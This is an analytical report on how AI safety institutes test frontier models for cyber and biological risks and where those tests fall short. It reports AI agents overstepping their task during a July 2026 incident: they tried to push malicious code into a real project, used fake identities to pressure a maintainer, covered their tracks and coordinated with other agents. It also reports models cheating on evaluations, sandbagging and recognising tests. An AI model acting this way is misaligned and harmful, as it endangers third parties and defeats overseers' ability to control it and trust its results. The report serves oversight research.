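Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a simulation of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that automatically protects individual computers. Each model started with a network connection but no login, and had to recover a credential for the main administrator account in the research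 section. The testers told each model only its goal.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical problem cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

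The table gives the number of complete attacks on each range. The last column is the standard 95% confidence interval for each model's success rate on that range, calculated from the number of attempts.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
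| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The change on Zero Energy, from no successes to success on every attempt, is hard to attribute to chance, but it may make the improvement look larger than it is. Zero Energy has no planted route and so no agreed steps to count, which means a model that nearly gets in scores the same as one that makes no progress.

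Results from another tester, the security company Irregular, suggest a smaller jump. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" challenges.

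The UK AISI also misconfigured a router in Zero Energy, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer computers. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any conclusion about how well the network's defences would hold. The next version will test models starting from both inside and outside the network.

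### What the ranges omit

The largest omission is people defending the network. The Last Ones had no defenders, and a model was not penalised for setting off an alarm. After testing Mythos Preview, the UK AISI said it would work on ranges with active monitoring, protection on individual computers and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team and no human or AI responding to incidents. Having defenders could matter a lot in a 15-hour run, because a team that noticed the intruder in the first hour or two might have had time to cut it off.

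Zero Energy differed from real networks in other ways too. The testers had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Both helped the attacker. But the network had none of the careless employees or forgotten old machines that real attackers often exploit.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

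Sceptics had already questioned earlier results of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because safeguards or a lack of interested attackers could also have prevented one.

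Tests on real systems can help to settle whether the skills measured on cyber ranges carry over to real networks. The UK AISI ran a small test of this kind, in which several frontier models looked for weaknesses in its own research platform. One model used less than £150 worth of tokens to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. The UK AISI says its engineers could follow the route but would probably not have found it in a routine review. This is only one case, and the institute had invited the attack, but it suggests that the skills do carry over.

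### Why cyber is the easiest domain to cover

A computer can check most cyber results immediately. If a model submits the right credential, it has broken in, and nobody has to judge whether its plan would have worked. The test also closely resembles a real attack, because a model takes much the same actions against a simulated network as against a real one. Biology testers have to rely on much rougher substitutes.

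Repeating a cyber test is cheap. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy costs $168, so more than 11,000 runs would cost as much as Active Site's single laboratory trial. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of cyber testing, because the $168 excludes the five months spent building the range. But once a range exists, the institute can run each new model on it within days.

Cyber testing also draws on expertise that governments already have. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy and published advice alongside the results. The NSA and CISA, which help lead work on the classified American benchmark, have similar expertise. So the usual argument for a dedicated institute is weaker here than in biology. The NCSC could probably run a good range itself if it had the models. The UK AISI adds access to versions with their safeguards off, and engineers who know how to get the best performance from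 them.

Cyber ranges mostly measure what a model can do alone. The Zero Energy test, for example, did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker, who could steer them away from dead ends. To measure uplift, an institute needs trials with people, like the one RAND ran for the UK AISI.

### The July 2026 incident

Cyber tests can also cause harm, because testers give a capable model attack tools and switch off its safeguards. On 28 July 2026, the UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes what the team found.

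The institute had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

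In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can use and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

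Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved such actions. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because some runs influenced others and the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible without exceeding its limits. But agents also exceeded their limits in runs where the instructions were correct. Out-Law notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

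The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of its isolated environment. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. However, the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and the alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no live monitoring of the test itself. One of the main reasons the code did no damage was that the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part in a test, rejected it. The institute acknowledged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

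The institute promised several changes. Staff now have to justify giving a test internet access, which used to be the default on its ranges. The institute is also adding tighter controls over what agents can reach, monitoring that can flag or block their actions during a test, and extra checks that they can solve each task in the intended way. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The Zero Energy tests ran offline, with separate monitoring to keep the models within bounds, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

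Keeping models offline makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker could look things up and download tools. Testers may also think a model is offline when it isn't. Anthropic found four other incidents in cyber tests that an outside partner had built. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. This error, the faulty instructions in July and the router in Zero Energy are three setup errors that specialists made in cyber tests in 2026. A sector regulator that built its own range would have to assume it would make similar mistakes, and pay for isolation and live monitoring as well as the tests.

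The UK AISI now also uses simulations to test whether models carry out unauthorised attacks. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks on the software supply chain (code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

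## When tests understate what a model can do

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy range. The UK AISI learned only that the model didn't break in with the tools, attempts and computing time that the testers gave it. If any of these fell short, someone with better software or more patience might succeed with the same model. A minister who read only that the model failed might miss this possibility and conclude that it cannot break into a well-defended network.

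### Counting failures

Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 2% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no successes. A criminal who tries 100 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Testers don't know the model's true success rate, so they use the failures to estimate an upper limit. They usually find the success rate *p* at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.26, so after ten failures, testers can be fairly confident only that the model succeeds less than about one time in four.

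| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Ruling out a 2% success rate takes 149 failures in a row. The median cost of a successful GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy is $429, so 149 runs at that price would cost about $64,000, which a government can easily afford. That many attempts are hardly practical in a wet lab, where each one can take weeks.

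An institute needs to rule out lower success rates when a failed attempt sets the attacker back less. A hacker who fails against one company can try another the next day, although a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders. Someone who ruins a cell culture loses weeks of work. Low success rates therefore matter more in cyber, where tests are also cheap. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise enough.

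These calculations all assume that the attempts are independent. If a model fails for the same reason every time, 149 failures are little more informative than ten, and that reason may be a problem with the test.

### Weak prompts and tools

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) looks into why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

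OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the benchmark's organisers later measured a large effect too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to its developer's features. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize keeps the standard software so that it can compare companies fairly. An institute looking for dangers, however, needs the best software it can get, since attackers can choose theirs. The developer usually knows most about which settings help. For METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a setup guide for outside assessors and a version of the model without safeguards. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, but it would also have to ask which settings to turn on.

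Prompts don't transfer reliably between models either. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a conversation came from a test, and found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. An institute that reuses last year's prompts may therefore record a drop in ability when the prompts simply don't suit this year's model.

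### Too little computing time

Most tests stop a model once it has used a fixed number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, measures the effect of raising that limit. It covers six frontier models on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and general expert knowledge, with ten runs per task, and adds the institute's earlier results on two cyber tests. The table gives the average gain on the five main benchmarks when the limit is raised from the top of the usual range to the institute's own limit.

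| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

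The gains on the first two varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The software benchmarks gained little because their usual limits were already generous. On HealthBench, even a limit 600 times higher made almost no difference. The institute suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. If so, low limits probably distort cyber tests more than tests of written biological advice, though the study included no biological weapons tests.

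AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for policymakers, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's single-skill cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. These are often the tasks that worry governments most.

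The token limit also changes the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, it was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The second figure is rough because the longest task in the set would take an expert about 12 hours. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The institute had earlier estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would shorten that to roughly 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods. An agency that planned around tests at the lower limit would underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

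McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per run. This raised scores above those for the first answer alone, by amounts ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, models gained 25.2 points with automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 without it. Hackers get this kind of feedback constantly, such as when they try a stolen password, while a novice following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks for it.

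These scores can also overstate what a model can do. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Someone who can't tell which answer is right would get less from the model than the headline score suggests.

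The institute now tests frontier models at several limits and is trying to find the smallest that gives a trustworthy result. It also wants to use cheap runs to predict the results of expensive ones. A regulator with a small budget would need such predictions even more than the institute does.

### Cheating

A model's score can also have little to do with the ability being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as any shortcut that goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. AISI had an AI monitor read the record of each cyber run. Staff adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating they had found by hand.

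All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* takes the rates from the institute's charts. GPT-5.4 tried most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. These are minimum figures, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. Models commonly searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems other than the target. In one task that a mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

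Asking a model whether it has cheated doesn't work well. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence, and in 87% of the cases involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model wrote no reasoning for the action in question. So the institute's staff also read transcripts before publishing results, and to the best of their knowledge they have missed no successful cheating. If reading one transcript took half an hour, reading 475 would take one person six weeks, longer than the 30 days that the American executive order allows.

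The American centre, then called CAISI, had looked for the same problem in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman describe how it built an AI tool to search its old test records. They divide cheating into solution contamination, where a model finds the solution somewhere it shouldn't be, and grader gaming, where it exploits the scoring system. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3% of records contained a success achieved by looking up answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the figures were 0.1% for contamination and 0.2% for gaming. The rate was higher on the centre's internal CVE-Bench, at 4.8%, because models crashed the target server by flooding it instead of exploiting a particular flaw.

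These percentages count successful cheats, while the British ones count attempts, so they don't show that models cheated less in America. Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly, and agreeing on which tools a model may use for each benchmark.

Cheating normally makes a score too high, but counting it as failure can make the score too low, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. METR (2026) had this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, this time at a 50% success rate. Counting cheating as failure, its standard method, gave 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours, and leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't trust any of the three numbers. It judged that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals, partly based on other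 scores that OpenAI supplied, which is awkward for an independent tester.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AISI, showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were tests. A model's score was roughly the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

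The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly. Unprompted signs that a model has recognised a test are much rarer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found them in under 5% of runs in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls its very low count a lower bound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined.

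It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it misbehave more in some tests designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, had similar doubts about its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

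Those cases mostly concern how a model chooses to behave. In a test of ability, recognizing the test lowers a model's score only if the model also holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to. That is evidence that the model can sandbag under pressure, but much weaker evidence that it does so on its own. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concluded in December 2025 that current methods may not detect sandbagging reliably, and that the more promising ones need deeper access than outside testers often get. Low computing limits and poor tools are much better documented as causes of low scores, and an institute can fix both today.

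### Scores that are too high

Tests can also overstate danger. If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model may remember them. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have leaked, and the model remembers those answers and can solve 40% of the other 80. It scores 20 plus 32, or 52, so an institute with a warning threshold of 50 would issue a warning about a model whose real level is 40.

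OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-bench Verified for measuring frontier models, citing flawed tests and leakage into training data. Models with internet access can also look up answers during a test. NIST reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks. Private questions help, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on sets that the public can't see. But testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so an institute also needs the developer to promise not to keep them.

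Even a secret test can be too easy. Cyber ranges have lacked human defenders, and laboratory trials have supplied participants with their materials. In mid-2025, models were beating experts on biology questions, but novices who used them did no better at the full set of laboratory tasks than novices who didn't. If an institute issued a warning over every high exam score, it would delay useful products, and ministers would soon stop listening.

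One test can easily have both kinds of fault, such as leaked questions that raise the score and a low computing limit that lowers it. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### Margins and monitoring

Drug and aircraft regulators also have to act on imperfect tests, and one way they do so is to use a safety margin. An airliner's structure must carry one and a half times the greatest load its designers expect in service. To set a starting dose for a drug's first trial in people, researchers following American guidance take the highest dose that did no observed harm in animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and normally divide it by at least ten.

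They also monitor products after approval. If none of the 3,000 people in a drug trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the arithmetic used above. An effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 will probably appear only after the drug is on sale, so manufacturers have to report suspected cases. Airlines likewise report serious faults, and the regulator can ground a type of aircraft.

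An institute could build in a similar margin by testing with more computing time than most attackers would pay for, and by treating partial progress through an attack as a warning, which is possible on The Last Ones because it counts the steps a model completes. The size of the margin is hard to choose because nobody has a theory of models comparable to what engineers know about how metal behaves between the expected load and the breaking point. Models can also improve abruptly, as they did on Zero Energy.

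Monitoring is easier to copy, at least in part. The UK AISI and CAISSI can already test models after release, so they could repeat old tests as tools improve and computing gets cheaper. Reports of real misuse are harder to get, because developers hold the records of users' conversations and Britain doesn't require them to report incidents. An institute would also need a wider safety margin before an open-weight model is released, because nobody can withdraw it afterward.

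## Capabilities for which no test exists

A safety margin can make up for a weak test, but it can't help with an ability that nobody has tested. The institutes mostly start from a harm they already fear and work backwards to a test, which works well once somebody has thought of the harm. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes how its autonomy team does this with methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. To test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, the team split that ability into smaller ones, such as smuggling out a model's weights undetected, and wrote 50 tasks to cover them.

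### What the lists leave out

The UK AISI has six research areas. It chooses risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government team is well suited to work on. NIST tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives three examples. The EU's list of risks is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act.

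| Risk | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Not named | Named |
| Manipulation of people | Named | Not named | Named |
| Fraud and other crime | Named | Not named | Only under a general duty |
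| Wider effects on society | Named | Not named | Only under a general duty |

CAISI has the shortest list of risks, though it also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The list introduces its three examples with "such as", so it leaves room for others. But the requirement that risks be "demonstrable" is awkward for new dangers, because people usually need a test to demonstrate one.

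The British list is broader, but it can include risks for which no good tests exist. In a job advertisement in early 2026, AISI wrote that risk models for AI agents "remain far less developed" than those for cyber and for chemistry and biology. AISI also keeps its work on dual-use science out of the public agenda, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check that part for gaps.

The UK AISI says that its list may change and that it will keep looking for new risks. Under the EU Code, developers must also look beyond the Code's list and consider what their models could do to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples range from major accidents to public mental health and the concentration of power. The developer then decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models,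 have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

This duty falls on the developer, which has little commercial reason to find more risks. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of studying a risk the developer has already identified, so the developer has no clear duty to explore risks it hasn't identified.

The EU AI Office could look for some of these capabilities itself. However, the experts who led the chapter's drafting warned in July 2025 that the office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job", and they asked for a foresight unit. The office has since hired contractors, and according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI will regularly brief the Commission on new models, sources of risk and incidents. That contract covers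 only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Some critics had the opposite worry about the Code's first draft. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* argued that devoting so much effort to the listed categories would leave too little for risks with better recent evidence. Adding more speculative categories would make that problem worse.

### Skills that combine

The Code names 14 kinds of capability that can contribute to systemic risk, from cyber offence to controlling physical systems. They make 91 pairs and 364 groups of three. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but nobody could test them all. Testing each capability separately can miss what a model does when it combines two.

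Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%. A test of written protocols measures planning, and Active Site's trial measured what novices could do by hand. Neither would measure a model's ability to plan the work and have robots carry it out. An attacker would still need access to such a laboratory, which few people have.

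Models can also have the separate skills a job requires and still fail at the whole job, as they did in the UK AISI's 2025 tests of DNA design. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented procedures but had more mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity.

Biosecurity researchers currently worry most about the combination of coding and biology. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the field used to divide AI risks into two groups. Chatbots could give novices knowledge they lacked, while specialist biological models, such as those that predict or design proteins, could extend what experts can do. A coding agent connects the two, because it could help someone modify a specialist model or build a new one. General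 models can also help people choose and operate existing specialist tools, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a specialist model can't assess its user's intent or refuse a request. Its safety depends mainly on the controls around it. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiers of access, which would also make it easier to oversee how people use the tools. Such controls work best if someone who is refused access can't easily build a substitute.

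### Rebuilding biological tools from a paper

In October 2026 the UK AISI and SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents can build those substitutes. The team knew of no earlier study of the question, although separate tests of coding and biology had existed for years.

The researchers chose three tools of increasing complexity. The simplest, which they don't name for commercial reasons, designs drug-like molecules, and its developer has never released the code. The second, ProteinMPNN, proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. The third, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein structures, and they tested only its most basic function.

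Four coding agents tried to rebuild each tool. They had no internet access, but the researchers gave them training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Each combination of agent, tool and text was attempted three times, for a total of 72 attempts. Each attempt had 12 hours and one modest graphics processor. A separate computer then scored the new tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original's score. A fifth agent, Claude Fable 5, refused the task.

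| Agent | Molecule tool, full paper | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% | 99.6% (invalid) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

These scores are averages of three attempts. The agent was working towards that one measure and the original developers were not, so a score above 100% doesn't mean the agent built a better tool.

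GPT-5.6 Sol got a seemingly successful score on RFdiffusion3 by building a lookup table of known proteins, and between 86% and 98% of its "new" structures were near-copies of them. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempt, but almost none of its structures contained beta sheets, a common building block of proteins, while 98 of the original tool's 100 structures did. The researchers therefore don't count any attempt at RFdiffusion3 as a clear success.

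That failure may have more to do with the 12-hour limit than with the agents. When the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's own training code on the same hardware for 12 hours, it scored 0%. ProteinMPNN's own code scored 89%, and Claude Opus 5 beat that score when given only the abstract.

The agents may also have remembered some of the answers. An AI judge found clear signs of this in seven attempts and weaker signs in 17 more. Most of these involved ProteinMPNN, whose code has been public for years. The molecule tool is better evidence here because its code is private, but its measure was too easy. The score counted how many proposed molecules were chemically valid and did not measure whether they would do anything useful or dangerous in the body.

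Even with these weaknesses, the study should worry developers who rely on keeping their code private. An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool, whereas retraining AlphaFold2, a well-known protein model, from scratch took dozens of academics. Publishing less about a tool may not help much either, since access to the full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score only from 84.5% to 92.2% and made almost no difference for the molecule tool. Claude Fable 5's refusal also offers limited protection, because Kimi K3, which anyone can download, did reasonably well.

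But the researchers gave the agents the training data, and for a tool that handles dangerous pathogens, the data may be the hardest part to get. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest looking further into controls on data, which seems right. Three tools are too few to show the agents' limits, and the researchers didn't ask the agents to build anything dangerous.

### Whether skills rise together

An institute might not need to test every combination if all of a model's abilities improved together. It could track one capability index, which merges scores from many tests into a single number, and treat a high score as a warning about abilities it had not tested.

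The UK AI Security Institute cites METR's finding that the length of tasks models can complete has grown in many fields, including mathematics, competitive programming and using a computer by sight, with similar doubling times. But one ability can stay well ahead of another that grows at the same speed. If both double every eight months and one is four times the other, the weaker ability is 16 months behind. An institute that relied on the average would detect the stronger one late.

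An index that correlates closely with a test can still underpredict some models' scores by a wide margin. Suppose an index and a biology test have a correlation of 0.9 across many models. The index then accounts for 81% of the variation in biology scores (0.9²), and the typical prediction error is 44% of the scores' standard deviation (√(1 − 0.81)). If that standard deviation is 15 points, the error is about 6.5 points. Roughly one model in 40 would beat its prediction by 13 points or more, so an institute that tests dozens of models should expect to find one.

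Scores on different AI tests can correlate strongly simply because newer models are better at nearly everything. Such a correlation may not help an institute predict which of two models released in the same month is better at a particular ability. If no test of that ability exists, nobody can calculate how closely an index tracks it.

AI abilities have risen at different times. Models overtook experts in biology before chemistry, and they outscored virologists on written tests while still giving novices little clear help in the laboratory. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes agents that can update and speed up old scientific programs but can't judge whether the science is right. In the coding-agent study, Kimi K3 came second on ProteinMPNN when given the full paper but scored zero in all six attempts at RFdiffusion3, the harder tool. Qwen3.8-2.4T came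 last on ProteinMPNN but reached 54.7% in one attempt at RFdiffusion3.

An index is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. The UK AISI wants to predict a new model's scores before testing it, partly from older models' results, and the EU Code calls for developers to estimate when their models will reach the next level of each risk for which they have defined levels. A model that does much better than predicted deserves a wider search, as Mythos Preview did when it exceeded the institute's cyber trend, but the institute can't use the prediction to work out what to search for.

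### Searching without a fixed test

The most direct way to search for capabilities that no test covers is to let experts explore a model. The UK AISI calls this expert probing and does it both before and after a model's release, using teams that combine cyber and AI specialists. The teams look for the most a model can do and the least human help it needs. The institute says this imitates a sophisticated attacker better than automated tests do. It hasn't published a list of abilities found this way, so it is hard to know how often probing finds something new.

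In April 2026 AISI reported a surprising result from one of its more exploratory exercises. It had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a closed test environment to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

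Experts tend to explore what they already know about, so it helps to involve more kinds of people. In November 2024 the UK AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but its later blog headlines include no announcement of results. The EU Code would let outsiders try unusual ideas without first persuading an institute that the ideas are worth testing. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. Developers can't normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

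Monitoring how people use models could reveal uses that no tester imagined. The UK AISI has studied what tasks people give AI agents by analysing 177,000 tools that the agents use. It found that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes jobs such as transferring assets. The EU AI Office encourages developers to do similar work. At a meeting in July 2026, it explained how they could use usage records to assess risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Developers hold most of these records.

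Incident reports have produced the clearest example of a new test. In July 2026, agents acted against real people and left messages for one another. The UK AISI had partly foreseen this. Its 2025 agenda proposed studying whether agents might collude inside a developer's systems, but the behaviour appeared in a routine evaluation of cyber ability. The institute then warned that harm could come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who deliberately misuse public models, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Its simulations of unauthorised supply-chain attacks followed within two months.

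By then the institute had also searched about 40,000 records of its old tests (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). Any institute that keeps such records could do the same, with few resources, to look for a danger that nobody had in mind when it ran the tests.

NIST's public description of CAISI's work doesn't mention expert probing, bounties, monitoring of ordinary use or incident reports. The centre may do some of this privately. It has searched its own test records for cheating by AI models.

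### What specialists might notice first

People who know a field well sometimes notice things that model testers miss. In the July incident, a GitHub user who had no part in the test flagged the agent's code as malicious. The institute learned of the problem from its own security alert, and it isn't clear which happened first. The user recognised the attack from the code alone, without knowing that an AI had written it.

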